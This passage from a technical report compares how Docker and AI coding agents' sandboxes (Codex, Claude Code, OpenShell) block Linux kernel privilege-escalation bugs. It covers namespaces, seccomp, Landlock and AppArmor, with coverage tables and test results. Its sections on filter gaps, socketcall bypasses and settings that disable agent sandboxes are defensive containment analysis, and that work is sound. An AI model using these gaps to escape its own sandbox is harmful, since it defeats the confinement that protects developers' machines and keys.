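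Ubuntu, Debian and some other distributions have long included a switch that turns off unprivileged user namespaces for the whole machine. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* describes this switch as a "big hammer" suitable only for emergencies. It breaks desktop environments, container software and Flatpak, a widely used system for installing sandboxed applications. Red Hat's *CVE-2022-0185* recommends mitigating that vulnerability by disabling user namespaces on machines that run no containers, but warns against doing so on container platforms, which need them.

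### Ubuntu's restriction and its exceptions

Ubuntu has tried to limit user namespaces to the programs that need them. It first offered this restriction as an option and later turned it on by default. *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10* (Loutfi, 2023) explains the design. A program without administrator powers can create a user namespace only if AppArmor, the access-control system Ubuntu already included, has a profile that grants it permission. Ubuntu's developers searched their package archive for programs that use user namespaces and wrote profiles for them. Writing complete rules for every program was not feasible, so many of these profiles grant the permission and otherwise leave the program unrestricted.

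The profiles identify a program by its location on disk. A program from outside Ubuntu's archive, or one installed in an unusual place, may have no profile and so fail to create its sandbox. Loutfi thought the list might never be complete and asked software makers to supply their own profiles.

Researchers have found gaps in the restriction, and the OVSwrap exploit got past it on Ubuntu 24.04 but not on 26.04. Ubuntu's developers reply that they meant the restriction to reduce the kernel code an attacker can reach, not to stop exploits directly, and that imperfect protection is better than none.

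Bubblewrap can start any program inside a new user namespace, so if AppArmor let it do this freely, an attacker could launch an exploit through it. Ubuntu therefore planned at first to give it no profile, according to a bug report copied by The Mail Archive. The developers later announced a more limited profile, described on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker. The profile lets bubblewrap create its sandbox but denies the programs it starts any privileges inside the user namespace. This preserves most of the sandbox's value while withholding the privileges needed to exploit CVE-2022-0185 and the later bugs.

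Coding agents have still had trouble with the restriction. OpenAI's Codex stopped working on some Ubuntu machines when version 0.115.0 started using its own copy of bubblewrap. Ubuntu's profile applied only to the system's copy, so the kernel blocked Codex's copy from setting up the sandbox. The fix, which viyatb-oai describes in *fix(linux-sandbox): prefer system /usr/bin/bwrap when available*, was to make Codex use the system's copy wherever one exists.

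Users of other agents have made exceptions themselves. *Unblocking Claude Code Sandbox bwrap issue* (bachsofttrick, 2026) describes adding an AppArmor profile for bubblewrap after the sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repeatedly failed to set up its network. On the forum of Cursor, another coding agent, a reply to a similar complaint recommended a workaround that keeps AppArmor's protection, but also suggested turning off the restriction for the whole machine as a quick fix.

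With either repair, a developer may weaken the machine's defence against kernel exploits in order to turn on a sandbox. Switching off the restriction lets every program on the machine create user namespaces again, and according to Ubuntu's release notes, quoted on Launchpad, the machine then has no protection against exploits that abuse them. An exception for bubblewrap is little safer in practice if the new profile leaves the programs that bubblewrap starts unrestricted, because any process that can run bubblewrap can then get a user namespace through it.

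### Disable the feature, or stop the sandbox from using it again?

The best argument for disabling unprivileged user namespaces by default is that it protects against bugs nobody has found yet. CVE-2024-1086 was in the kernel for almost ten years, and during that time an ordinary user could not exploit it on a machine with the feature disabled. A developer commented on Launchpad that most privilege escalation attacks on Ubuntu over several years had used user namespaces at some stage. Loutfi writes that 44% of the exploits in a Google report used them, but the Google post linked as the source does not include that number. Google has offered a bonus in kernelCTF for exploits that work without user namespaces, which suggests that its engineers consider such exploits harder to produce.

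Disabling user namespaces causes few problems on a server that runs one well-understood program. On a developer's machine, it may stop the browser's sandbox, the agent's sandbox and any containers from working, and some people will probably then run those programs without confinement. An agent's sandbox protects private files from mistaken or malicious commands, the great majority of which contain no kernel exploit, so losing the sandbox to block one type of exploit could easily leave the developer worse off.

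The alternative is to keep user namespaces enabled but have the agent's helper create the sandbox's namespaces and then block the creation of any more before it starts the untrusted program. A seccomp filter can block them, as Docker's does, and so can the newest version of Landlock or a restrictive AppArmor profile. CrowdStrike's test supports this approach, since whether the container could obtain CAP_SYS_ADMIN depended only on the seccomp filter.

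The helper must also ensure that the program keeps no capabilities in its existing namespace. Manizada warns that disabling user namespaces would not protect against OVSwrap if a container already held CAP_NET_ADMIN over its own network. Escaping such a container should be possible in principle, though Manizada had not tested it. Likewise, banning new namespaces in an agent's sandbox achieves little if the tests run as administrator of the existing one.

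Such a ban would break some legitimate work. A test suite that starts a browser may need a user namespace for the browser's own sandbox, and a project that builds containers may need several. The developer would have to grant an exception or run that work elsewhere. A ban inside the sandbox also doesn't restrict programs running outside it on the same machine, such as downloaded malware.

If the aim is just to keep a coding agent's tests from breaking out of the sandbox, blocking the creation of further user namespaces inside it looks like the better choice. This would have closed the ordinary route to all four bugs, provided that the tests held no capabilities in the sandbox, and the sandbox would have kept working. Disabling user namespaces across the machine makes more sense where nobody needs them, or temporarily until a fix arrives. Neither measure would have stopped Dirty Pipe, GhostLock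 or Bad Epoll, which don't need a user namespace.

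## Which root exploits depend on optional kernel features that a filter can remove?

Copy Fail, PinTheft and half of Dirty Frag, all made public in spring 2026, rely on socket types that hardly any program uses. In 2022 and 2023, most of the kernel exploits researchers submitted to Google used io_uring, a fast interface for input and output that few programs need. A sandbox can block all of these features and still run most compilers and tests, so rules written in advance would have stopped many of the exploits. Docker wrote such a rule for sockets in 2016, withdrew it, and returned to the idea ten years later.

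### io_uring

A program normally makes a separate system call for each operation it wants from the kernel. With io_uring, it puts its requests in a queue in memory shared with the kernel, and a single call can start many of them. This saves time in programs that read and write a lot of data, such as databases.

The queue also makes seccomp much less useful. A filter receives the arguments of the call that starts the work, but it cannot read the requests in the queue, so it cannot distinguish a program that is about to read a file from one that is about to create a socket. Axboe, who maintains io_uring, acknowledged in *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions* (2026) that tools like Docker could do little about io_uring with seccomp except turn it off.

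In June 2023, Google reported that 60% of the past year's submissions to the reward programme that later became kernelCTF had exploited io_uring. Google had paid about $1 million for these submissions, out of $1.8 million since the programme began. Every submission that got past Google's experimental defences used an io_uring bug. Google limited io_uring in its own products and wrote that it considered the interface "safe only for use by trusted components".

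The 60% is a share of submissions, not of kernel bugs. Researchers look for the easiest way to a reward, and one successful exploit draws other researchers to the same code. The maximum reward had also risen from $50,000 in 2021 to $133,000 in August 2022, which gave them more reason to look. Without io_uring, some of them would have found bugs elsewhere. Still, a machine with io_uring turned off would have been safe from more than half of that year's submitted exploits, with little effect on most programs.

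Docker also blocked io_uring. The 2024 bug report *io_uring is blocked by the default seccomp profile* criticizes Docker Engine 25.0 for blocking it while still allowing an older set of calls for similar work. Docker Desktop, the version for personal computers, blocked io_uring too in release 4.42.0. At least a few developers evidently wanted the feature. On Docker's forum, Krasikov asked how to get it back, because switching off the seccomp filter had not helped.

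Google's figure is more than three years old, and sandboxes now have an alternative to turning io_uring off. According to Leemhuis, Linux 7.0 includes filters made for io_uring. Axboe (2026) explains in *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support* that an older mechanism could only allow or block each kind of operation, while the new filters can check details such as the type of socket requested. The kernel copies the request's data into its own memory before the filter runs, so the filter can examine data that seccomp cannot. As with seccomp, child processes inherit the filters and cannot loosen them.

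A sandbox on a recent kernel can therefore allow io_uring for ordinary files and refuse it for unusual sockets. The new filters do less against bugs in io_uring itself, because the kernel runs the code that manages the queue and prepares the request before a filter makes its decision. Turning io_uring off is still safer for untrusted code, and Docker's default filter continues to block it.

### Copy Fail and the kernel's cryptography sockets

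Most programs encrypt data with a library such as OpenSSL, which runs inside the program's own process. Since 2010, Linux has also let programs send data to the kernel for encryption through a type of socket called AF_ALG. It was meant to give programs access to special encryption hardware, but few ever used it that way, according to *[PATCH 6.1] crypto* (Biggers, 2026). Biggers, who works on the kernel's cryptography code, had already named the main remaining users in *Re* (Biggers, 2026), a message to a security mailing list. They are the wireless program iwd, the Bluetooth program bluez and, with certain options, the disk encryption tool cryptsetup.

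LWN's *A security bug in AEAD sockets* (2026) explains how Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) lets an attacker write to the page cache through this interface. When a program uses splice to send a file to an AF_ALG socket, the socket refers directly to the file's cached pages. After a 2017 change, the kernel could write four bytes chosen by the attacker into those pages while processing the data. The published exploit needs one particular algorithm, which iwd does not use and which Biggers saw no reason to offer to programs.

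The exploit worked on kernels going back to 2017, but it failed on the 6.1 stable series because developers had accidentally removed AF_ALG's support for working directly on cached pages in 2025. They had copied over one part of a larger change without the part that made it work.

In July 2026 developers deliberately applied the same fix to other stable kernels, which now make their own copy of the data before encrypting it. Programs that splice files into AF_ALG sockets still work, but a little more slowly. Biggers checked that the change would have stopped the Copy Fail exploit.

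Removing AF_ALG altogether would protect against more than this one bug, since Biggers thought there had been at least four privilege escalations in it over the previous year. A distribution can already build its kernel without AF_ALG, but general-purpose distributions keep it for iwd and the few other programs that need it. Kernel developers also have a firm rule against breaking existing programs. Because of iwd, they have not even been able to drop MD4, which cryptographers abandoned long ago. Linux 7.2 marks AF_ALG as deprecated, according to OSTechNix, but that only discourages its use.

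A coding agent's sandbox avoids this problem because it can block AF_ALG for the tests it runs and leave it available to the rest of the machine. The developer's laptop may need iwd, which uses AF_ALG, to connect to a wireless network, but the tests don't.

### How Docker blocked AF_ALG

When Copy Fail became public, Docker's default settings let any container create AF_ALG sockets. A process in one container could therefore change the file contents read by the host and by other containers that shared the same image layers, which are the sets of files Docker builds containers from. Docker (2026) describes its attempts to prevent this, the first of which broke other software.

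A program that creates a socket normally passes the socket's type as a plain number in the first argument of the system call, so seccomp can check it. Docker 29.4.2, released on 1 May, two days after the disclosure, used this check to block AF_ALG. But Linux also has an older call, socketcall, which programs can use to create sockets, connect them and perform several other operations. It takes a pointer to its arguments, which seccomp cannot follow. Docker could not block only AF_ALG within socketcall, so it blocked the whole call.

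When a Docker release blocked the socketcall system call, many 32-bit programs lost networking, including the game server tool SteamCMD and some uses of Wine, which runs Windows programs on Linux. Docker's engineers had assumed the block would affect only old programs, because Linux 4.3 had given 32-bit programs direct calls for sockets. But Go still uses socketcall in every 32-bit program, as do older versions of the standard C library. Blocking the call only in 32-bit containers would have left a way around the filter, since a 64-bit process can also make 32-bit system calls.

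In its release notes, Docker (2026) offered affected users another filter that allowed socketcall again, but warned that code in a container with this filter could still exploit Copy Fail through that call.

Docker 29.4.3, released on 6 May, moved the rule to AppArmor and to SELinux, a similar access-control system on Fedora and Red Hat systems. Both check the request when the kernel creates the socket. By then the kernel has read the arguments, so the check works whichever system call the program used. Docker unblocked socketcall and kept the seccomp rule for the direct call as a second layer.

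The new rule depends on how the host is set up. The SELinux version works only if the administrator has turned on SELinux support in Docker, which is off by default. On a machine with neither system, Docker's default rules still let a container reach AF_ALG through socketcall. The seccomp rule also relies on Docker blocking io_uring, because io_uring has its own operation for creating sockets.

An older Docker rule had the same gap. It blocked AF_VSOCK sockets, which let a virtual machine communicate with its host, but only when a container created them with the direct `socket` call. Containers could still create them through `socketcall` until Docker 29.8.0 added AppArmor and SELinux rules on 3 September.

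Despite these mistakes, the update helped people whose distributions had not yet released a fixed kernel. It took effect when the administrator restarted Docker, without a reboot. The main alternative was to stop the kernel from loading the AF_ALG code, which was possible only where the distribution had built that code as a separate module.

### Dirty Frag

Other parts of the kernel besides AF_ALG also processed cached file pages without copying them. In a second *Re* on 5 May 2026, Biggers (2026) warned that this technique exposes the pages to a large amount of code, all of which must avoid writing to them. He thought developers could remove it from rarely used features, but probably not from networking code where speed matters. Dirty Frag, which became public two days later, involved the same kind of fault in two network protocols.

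Dirty Frag consists of two bugs that Hyunwoo Kim found. CVE-2026-43284 is in the kernel's support for ESP, a protocol that many virtual private networks use to encrypt traffic. CVE-2026-43500 is in RxRPC, which mainly serves AFS, a network file system. *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability* (Tok, 2026) explains that, in both cases, a sender can place a reference to a cached file page in a network packet, and the receiving code then decrypts the packet in place, overwriting the cached page. Neither bug requires the attacker to win a race, so the attack is reliable.

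Accounts differ on whether an attacker needs both bugs. Tok writes that neither alone was reliable enough to gain root, and that each makes up for the other's gaps. Red Hat (2026) says that an attacker could use either one alone. *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026), from Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, also treats them as independent and warns that disabling only one of the two features leaves the other exploitable. It is safer for a sandbox designer to assume that one bug is enough.

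RxRPC and ESP need different rules. RxRPC has its own socket type, so a sandbox can block it as it can AF_ALG. ESP works beneath ordinary internet traffic, so a rule about socket types would not remove it. The University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* notes that the RxRPC attack works without creating namespaces, which implies that the ESP attack normally has to create one. If so, banning new namespaces inside the sandbox would help against the ESP bug but not the RxRPC bug.

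Before patched kernels were available, Canonical advised administrators to stop the kernel from loading the modules for both protocols. This would disconnect anyone whose private network used the kernel's ESP support and anyone who kept files on AFS. But it also protected machines against Fragnesia, another fault in the ESP modules that was disclosed soon afterwards, according to Canonical's *Fragnesia Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations*. Disabling only AF_ALG after Copy Fail did not protect machines against Dirty Frag, because Dirty Frag doesn't use AF_ALG.

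The published Dirty Frag exploit gained root on a machine without containers. Canonical thought Dirty Frag might also allow a container escape, though nobody had published an exploit that did so when Canonical wrote its advice.

### PinTheft

PinTheft (CVE-2026-43494), disclosed on 19 May 2026, needs two optional kernel features, Reliable Datagram Sockets (RDS) and io_uring. The bug is in RDS, a protocol mainly for high-performance computing. To send data without copying it, RDS reserves the sender's memory pages one at a time. If it fails partway through, it releases the pages already reserved. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43494* explains that the kernel then fails to reset a counter, so it can release the same pages twice. The announcement quoted in *Re* (Meissner, 2026) says that the exploit uses io_uring to turn this mistake into a change to the page cache.

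The published exploit needs both RDS sockets and io_uring, so blocking either one stops it. In May, Docker's default filter allowed RDS sockets but blocked io_uring, so the exploit should have failed in an ordinary Docker container. Blocking RDS itself would be more reliable, since an attacker might find a way to use the RDS bug without io_uring.

Ubuntu's default configuration already stopped the kernel from automatically loading a list of rarely used network protocols, including RDS. Arnold (2026), in *PinTheft Linux kernel vulnerability mitigation*, reports that every Ubuntu release was therefore safe by default, even though most contained the faulty code. Users who loaded RDS themselves became vulnerable. Arch Linux users faced the highest risk, according to Paganini (2026) in *PinTheft*.

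The same precaution did not protect Ubuntu from Dirty Frag. RxRPC is also a rarely used network protocol, but Ubuntu's default configuration still let the kernel load it, and Canonical had to tell administrators how to block it after the disclosure. A list of dangerous protocols prevents an attack only if its maintainers add the relevant protocol before an attacker exploits it.

### Listing what is allowed or what is forbidden

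A filter can use an allowlist, which permits only the features it lists, or a blocklist, which refuses only the features it lists. An allowlist blocks even features that its author has never heard of, while a blocklist protects only against those that someone already considers dangerous.

Docker's default seccomp filter is an allowlist of system calls, so containers cannot use a new Linux system call until Docker adds it to the list. But for the allowed call that creates sockets, Docker used a blocklist of address families. Before Copy Fail, the filter blocked only AF_VSOCK and permitted every other family, including AF_ALG, RxRPC and RDS. An allowlist of system calls can therefore still expose a lot of obscure kernel code.

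Docker had tried an allowlist for sockets before the Copy Fail bug existed. Cormack (2016), who worked at Docker, proposed it that December in *Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile*. He argued that distributions usually include many obsolete socket types whose code is "less likely to be properly audited". His list permitted only five types: sockets for communication within a machine, the two versions of the internet protocol, messages to and from the kernel, and raw network packets, which also require an administrator's capability. It left out AF_ALG, RxRPC and RDS.

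Docker adopted the change, then undid it after someone pointed out that a process could get around the rule with socketcall, as Cormack explains in *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"*. The same problem returned in 2026. The incomplete rule would still have stopped an exploit that used only the direct call, forcing its author to rewrite it, but Docker judged that a rule with a known bypass was not worth keeping. Docker version 29.10.0, released on 16 November 2026, finally blocked obsolete socket types in both the seccomp filter and the AppArmor profile.

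For a coding agent's sandbox, an allowlist of socket types would be much easier to maintain than one of system calls. Compilers and test runners use a wide and changing range of system calls, but almost all their communication goes through the internet protocols and local sockets. Projects that work with Bluetooth, car electronics or virtual machines would need exceptions. To close the socketcall gap, Cormack advised people who wanted the restriction to block all 32-bit system calls, so that seccomp could reliably check the remaining direct calls. This would have been unacceptable as a default for Docker, which has to run other people's old software. It would suit most coding agents' sandboxes, because a developer working on an ordinary 64-bit project would probably never notice the block.

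## What do seccomp, Landlock and namespaces block in today's coding agents?

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both use bubblewrap to confine commands on Linux, and both can add a seccomp filter that restricts sockets. When network access is off, Codex's filter lets a command create only local sockets, which connect processes on the same machine. Claude Code's optional filter blocks local sockets but allows other types. Codex's default settings should therefore stop Copy Fail and similar exploits, while Claude Code's probably would not. Neither agent has a rule that would stop Dirty Pipe, GhostLock or Bad Epoll.

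### Codex

Codex confines the model's commands unless the user chooses full access. In August 2025 it used Landlock and seccomp on Linux, according to OpenAI's *Platform sandboxing details* (2025). On 11 March 2026 OpenAI made bubblewrap the default and kept Landlock as an option, according to its *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026).

Bubblewrap gives each command its own user and process namespaces, plus a network namespace if network access is off. It mounts the whole file system read-only, then makes the project directory writable, then makes a few folders inside the project, such as `.git`, read-only again. OpenAI uses the older Landlock mode only for simpler policies, because that mode would not enforce some nested exceptions, such as a forbidden folder inside a writable one.

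The seccomp filter allows every system call that is not on its list. The list in OpenAI's source code includes the calls that open and accept network connections, most of those that send data, and ptrace, which lets one process inspect and control another. OpenAI (2026) added the three io_uring calls on 6 February. The filter allows the calls that create sockets only for AF_UNIX, the type used for local sockets. OpenAI left one call for receiving data unblocked because a common Rust code checker needs it to communicate with its child processes.

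Codex sets no_new_privs when it installs this filter or uses the Landlock mode. Otherwise it doesn't set it, because many installations of bubblewrap must start with root privileges. Bubblewrap then sets no_new_privs itself for the command it launches. The setting doesn't stop an exploit that takes control of the kernel directly.

### Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. It covers shell commands and the processes they start, but not the agent's built-in file tools or the local servers that give the model extra tools. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to exit instead, so some developers may wrongly believe their commands are sandboxed.

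When the sandbox is on, commands can write to the project and a temporary directory, and can read almost everything else on the computer. The sandbox blocks changes to certain files inside the project, such as shell startup files and Claude Code's own settings, because a command that edited them could make its own code run outside the sandbox later.

Claude Code runs commands in a network namespace that has no connection to the developer's network. To reach the internet, commands must go through a proxy program outside the sandbox that checks each host name against a list of allowed domains. Codex blocks internet sockets, but Claude Code cannot, because most tools use them to contact the proxy.

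Local sockets are a different risk because they can connect a command to a more privileged service outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket, for example, effectively grants access to the whole host. The optional filter is meant to prevent this, but it comes in a separate package, and the sandbox still starts without it.

Apache Magpie is an open-source project that runs Claude Code in a sandbox. Its guide, *Sandbox troubleshooting*, describes a test of the filter on Linux. A request for a local socket failed with a permission error, while the same request for an internet socket succeeded. The filter also broke signed Git commits, because the signing program could no longer contact the process that held the key. The test confirms the rule Anthropic describes, but it did not involve a kernel exploit.

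Anthropic says the sandbox is meant to control which files a command can change and which servers it can contact. Neither aim requires limiting how much kernel code a command can run, which may be why the filter is so narrow. Anthropic also says that the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary". Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, reports that the company uses stronger separation for some other products. Claude.ai uses gVisor, a program that handles most system calls itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel, and Claude Cowork runs in a full virtual machine.

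### OpenShell's stricter filter

NVIDIA's OpenShell, a system for running AI agents in a sandbox, goes further. Its seccomp filter originally restricted only socket types, but *fix(sandbox): harden seccomp filter to block dangerous syscalls* (johntmyers, 2026), merged on 2 April, added rules for nine more system calls.

The new rules block io_uring and bpf, a call that loads small programs into the kernel, because both expose parts of the kernel with an "extensive CVE history". They also block mounting file systems, reading another process's memory and creating user namespaces. Some of the rules stop programs from running directly from memory, where OpenShell's Landlock file rules would not apply.

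The developers added five tests with the change. These check that the filter compiles and contains the intended rules, not that any exploit fails.

Other projects use even stricter filters. *Seccomp-BPF syscall filtering*, the documentation of a Rust sandbox, describes a filter that kills any process making a system call not on an allowlist. Lix, a package manager that compiles software in a sandbox, adopted an allowlist in the same set of changes that blocked io_uring. Software can evidently be compiled under an allowlist, but a coding agent also has to run test suites and tools that its makers have never seen.

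### Which layers stop which bugs

In the table below, "documented" means the makers of the product or kernel feature describe the effect, "tested" means someone tried it, and "inferred" means it follows from the source code or the documented settings. The Codex column applies when network access is off, and the Claude Code column applies when the user has installed the optional filter.

| Class of bug | Namespaces | Codex's seccomp filter | Claude Code's seccomp filter | OpenShell's seccomp filter | Landlock |
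|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind ordinary calls (Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe, GhostLock, Bad Epoll) | Not blocked: the sandbox uses the host's kernel. Tested: GhostLock escaped from containers. | Not blocked: the filter allows file, pipe, lock and event calls. Inferred. | Not blocked: the rule covers only local sockets. Inferred. | Not blocked: the rules leave these calls available. Inferred. | Not blocked: the kernel's mistaken write passes no Landlock check. Inferred. |
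| Needing user namespaces (CVE-2022-0185, CVE-2024-1086, CVE-2026-23111, OVSwrap) | Not blocked: a program can normally create another namespace inside its own. Inferred. | Partly blocked: three of the four bugs also need a socket type that the filter refuses. Inferred. | Not blocked: the rule covers only local sockets. Inferred. | Partly blocked: a rule refuses new user namespaces, but a process may already hold the powers. Documented. | Partly blocked: only the newest version can refuse new namespaces. Documented. |
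| In optional features (Copy Fail, Dirty Frag, PinTheft, io_uring bugs) | Not blocked: containers with private networks could still create AF_ALG sockets. Documented. | Blocked: no io_uring, and no sockets except local ones. Inferred. | Not blocked: the rule covers only local sockets. Inferred. | Partly blocked: no io_uring, and limits on socket types. Documented. | Not blocked: Landlock leaves system calls to seccomp. Documented. |

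Codex's partial protection in the second row comes from its seccomp filter, which blocks the creation of netlink sockets. Programs use these sockets to exchange messages with the kernel, including to configure the packet filter and Open vSwitch. A test could create a user namespace and become its administrator, but it still could not create a netlink socket, so it could not send the malformed rules or instructions that CVE-2024-1086, CVE-2026-23111 and OVSwrap need. The filter would not have stopped CVE-2022-0185, which is in the code that sets up file systems and involves no socket.

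Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents a rule of its own against creating further user namespaces inside the sandbox. Such a rule takes care to write because several system calls can create a namespace. The newest, clone3, passes its options in memory that a seccomp filter cannot read. The Rust sandbox therefore blocks clone3 entirely and checks the options of the older clone call.

On Ubuntu, AppArmor can supply the missing rule. For Ubuntu 24.04, OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends loading Ubuntu's restrictive bubblewrap profile. It suggests turning off Ubuntu's restriction for the whole machine only if that profile is unavailable or doesn't help. Anthropic also asks users to add a profile, which it says applies to bubblewrap but not to the commands inside the sandbox. If so, Ubuntu's restriction still covers those commands, and the second row looks better for both agents on Ubuntu than on a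 distribution without one.

### Why Landlock alone stops few kernel exploits

In Codex's older mode, Landlock rules let a command read every file on the machine but write only to the project and to /dev/null, a special file that discards anything written to it. An ordinary attempt to change a system program therefore fails.

Copy Fail needs only read access to its target, which Landlock's rules allow, and GhostLock doesn't need to open a protected file. In both cases Landlock works as designed, but the kernel code that enforces its rules isn't triggered when the damage occurs.

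Landlock could make page cache exploits harder by stopping commands from reading files, but Codex's Landlock rules don't do this. The bubblewrap sandboxes in both agents don't either, because by default they let commands read nearly the whole file system. A command with a working page cache exploit could therefore target almost any program that the developer runs.

Claude Code has a setting that hides the developer's home directory and other places where users keep files. It would protect private keys and programs the developer has installed there, but it cannot hide the compilers and system libraries that commands need.

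The newest Landlock rules for restricting namespaces would protect against more kernel bugs, but Codex's older mode doesn't use them. OpenAI wrote that mode for the fifth version of the Landlock interface and used only the file rules. The mode applies whichever of its rules the running kernel supports and reports an error only if the kernel can enforce none of them.

### Why a network filter also removes optional features

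OpenAI wrote Codex's filter to keep commands off the network, and its protection against Copy Fail is a side effect. Linux uses the same system call to create internet sockets, sockets for the kernel's cryptographic interface (AF_ALG) and dozens of other types. OpenAI allowed only local sockets rather than listing the network types to refuse, so the filter also blocks AF_ALG, RxRPC, RDS and all other non-local types, including any with undiscovered bugs.

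Codex's filter already had this rule in February 2026, almost three months before Theori disclosed Copy Fail. Docker's default filter, which listed the forbidden types, needed an emergency update after the disclosure. The Codex rule should also stop the ESP half of Dirty Frag, because a command under the filter cannot create the internet sockets needed to send ESP traffic.

OpenAI probably blocked io_uring for a similar reason. Because io_uring can create sockets itself, a process could use it to bypass a network filter that allowed it. Blocking io_uring also removed a frequent target of kernel exploits.

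This protection is limited because Codex's filter blocks only the system calls that OpenAI listed. An optional kernel feature with its own unlisted system call stays available, even if hardly any program uses it. The filter also allows local sockets, whose kernel code contained the bug that Horn could exploit from Chrome's sandbox. Because the protection is a side effect of the network rules, a developer who later changes those rules might remove it without noticing.

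A network namespace gives the command an empty network but leaves the kernel code for each socket type in place, and most of that code will run even for a process with no network connection. Claude Code relies on the namespace and the proxy to control network access, so it can be as strict as Codex about which servers a command contacts while letting the command reach much more of the kernel.

### How settings change the result

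The most important setting in Codex is network access, which a developer may turn on so that a package manager can download a library. In OpenAI's source code, Codex doesn't install the seccomp filter when full network access is on. The command can then use io_uring and every socket type the kernel offers, and each cell in the Codex column changes to "not blocked". A developer could easily assume from the setting's name that it affects only which servers a command can contact.

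OpenAI also offers a middle option, in which commands reach the network only through a proxy. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the proxy must be turned on separately, and that network access without it is direct and unrestricted. With the proxy, commands stay in a separate network namespace, and a seccomp filter blocks new local sockets. OpenAI's description of this mode doesn't cover AF_ALG or other unusual socket types, so the results in the table may not apply to it.

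The safest arrangement is to download everything first and then run the tests with the network off. In OpenAI's cloud version of Codex, a setup phase with network access installs the project's dependencies, and the agent then works offline by default.

Allowing another domain in Claude Code has no comparable effect. The proxy checks domains outside the sandbox, so the filter and the kernel code available to the command stay the same. Allowing all local sockets does remove Claude Code's filter. makandra's *Claude Code Sandbox*, a guide from a web development firm, recommends this setting because tests otherwise cannot reach the project's database. The firm acknowledges that it makes every local socket on the machine available and considers the risk acceptable. The setting changes little for the kernel bugs in the table, since the filter would not have stopped them anyway. The greater danger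 is from the services behind those sockets.

Both agents can also run commands with no sandbox. Codex has a full-access mode, and Claude Code can retry a failed command outside the sandbox, often after asking the user. Users and administrators can disable these retries. An unsandboxed command can read the developer's keys without a kernel exploit, so for many people, whether the agent can run commands this way probably matters more than any row of the table.

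Bubblewrap often cannot create its namespaces inside a container. Claude Code has a weaker mode for this situation, which Anthropic recommends only where the container already provides enough isolation. OpenAI suggests configuring the container to provide the isolation and turning off Codex's own sandbox inside it. Docker's default filter then determines which kernel code the agent can reach. In recent versions, this filter is stricter than both Codex's sandbox when it allows full network access and Claude Code's documented filter. But without Codex's sandbox, malicious code in the project can reach everything else in the container, which OpenAI warns may include the developer's Codex credentials.

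## What share of known exploits has confinement stopped in tests?

*A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* (Lin, Lei and colleagues, 2018) tested 30 kernel root exploits inside default Docker containers, and 26 failed. A coding agent's sandbox would probably have stopped fewer, because it usually exposes the host's own files to commands and may let them create user namespaces. Later evidence, from bug bounties and a study of which kernel features different sandboxes leave open, suggests that a strict agent sandbox leaves roughly 10% to 40% of exploitable kernel bugs reachable, and a loose one about half or more.

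### Running published exploits inside Docker

Lin and colleagues collected their sample on 20 October 2017 from Exploit-db, a public database. They took the newest 100 Linux exploits in each of its four categories, all from 2016 and 2017, and dropped those that would probably fail in a container, such as attacks on browsers, which left 223. Of these, 41 failed even on ordinary Linux, in some cases because the vulnerable version of a program was no longer available. The researchers kept every working privilege escalation, but only one example of each group of other attacks that worked in a similar way. That left 88 exploits to try against Docker 17.09 with its default settings.

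Of the 88 exploits, 50 (56.82%) still worked, but 44 of those were attacks on web applications, servers and libraries. In these tests, the vulnerable program ran inside the container and the attack came from outside. All 31 attacks meant to take remote control of a program succeeded. A container doesn't fix flaws in the program it holds, so these results are weak evidence about whether a process can break out.

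For kernel exploits, the researchers ran the exploit itself inside the container, and six of 37 worked. Two of the six only disrupted the system. The other four gained root, compared with 30 that could do so on ordinary Linux, so the container stopped 87% of the kernel privilege escalations.

An exploit counted as a success only if it obtained all 38 capabilities that made up root's authority at the time. Docker gave its containers 14 of them, so an exploit that became root inside the container but kept only those 14 counted as a failure, even if it had triggered the kernel bug.

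Capabilities, seccomp and the access-control systems AppArmor and SELinux together stopped 86% of the 37 privilege escalations in the sample, seven of which attacked ordinary programs instead of the kernel. Namespaces and control groups stopped only eight exploits, or 22%. The shares overlap because more than one layer could stop the same exploit. Of the eight exploits, seven rewrote protected files such as the list of user accounts. The container had its own copy of these files, so the host's accounts were safe. The eighth needed a USB music device that wasn't visible inside the container.

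The layers also depended on each other. For example, two of the Dirty COW exploits needed ptrace, the system call for controlling another process. Docker's filter blocked ptrace, but would have allowed it if an administrator had given the container the matching capability.

### The same exploits in an agent's sandbox

Several of the 26 failures depended on Docker settings that a bubblewrap sandbox may not share. The table shows how the count changes as those settings change, with each row keeping the changes from the rows above it. Lin and colleagues measured the counts in the first two rows. The other two are inferences from their description of why each exploit failed.

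| Confinement | Exploits that gain root or alter protected host files, out of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Docker's defaults | 4 | 13% |
| The process also holds CAP_NET_ADMIN | 11 | 37% |
| It can also read the host's account files | 14 | 47% |
| It can also mount file systems | Up to 19 | Up to 63% |

Seven exploits failed only because Docker withholds CAP_NET_ADMIN, the capability for configuring networks, and all seven worked when the researchers granted it. The researchers counted them as successes in the rest of their analysis because real containers often need that capability. In an agent's sandbox, a test that can create its own user namespace can get the same capability over a private network, which would probably be enough for most of the seven to work.

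Three of the five Dirty COW exploits failed because they changed the container's account file instead of the host's. Lin and colleagues write that these exploits could gain root if the host's file were visible. Codex and Claude Code let commands read nearly the whole host file system by default, so the exploits would have found the host's file. Even if no_new_privs kept the process from becoming root, changing that file would be an escape.

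Five more exploits needed to mount file systems, which both AppArmor and Docker's seccomp filter prevented. A process in its own user namespace can mount some types of file system. But several of these exploits work by creating a program that starts with root's powers, and no_new_privs would keep the confined process from using it, so 19 is an upper limit.

With network access off, Codex would have done better than the lower rows suggest, because most of the 11 exploits in the second row attack networking code and need sockets that Codex's filter blocks.

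### Why a blocked exploit may not mean a blocked bug

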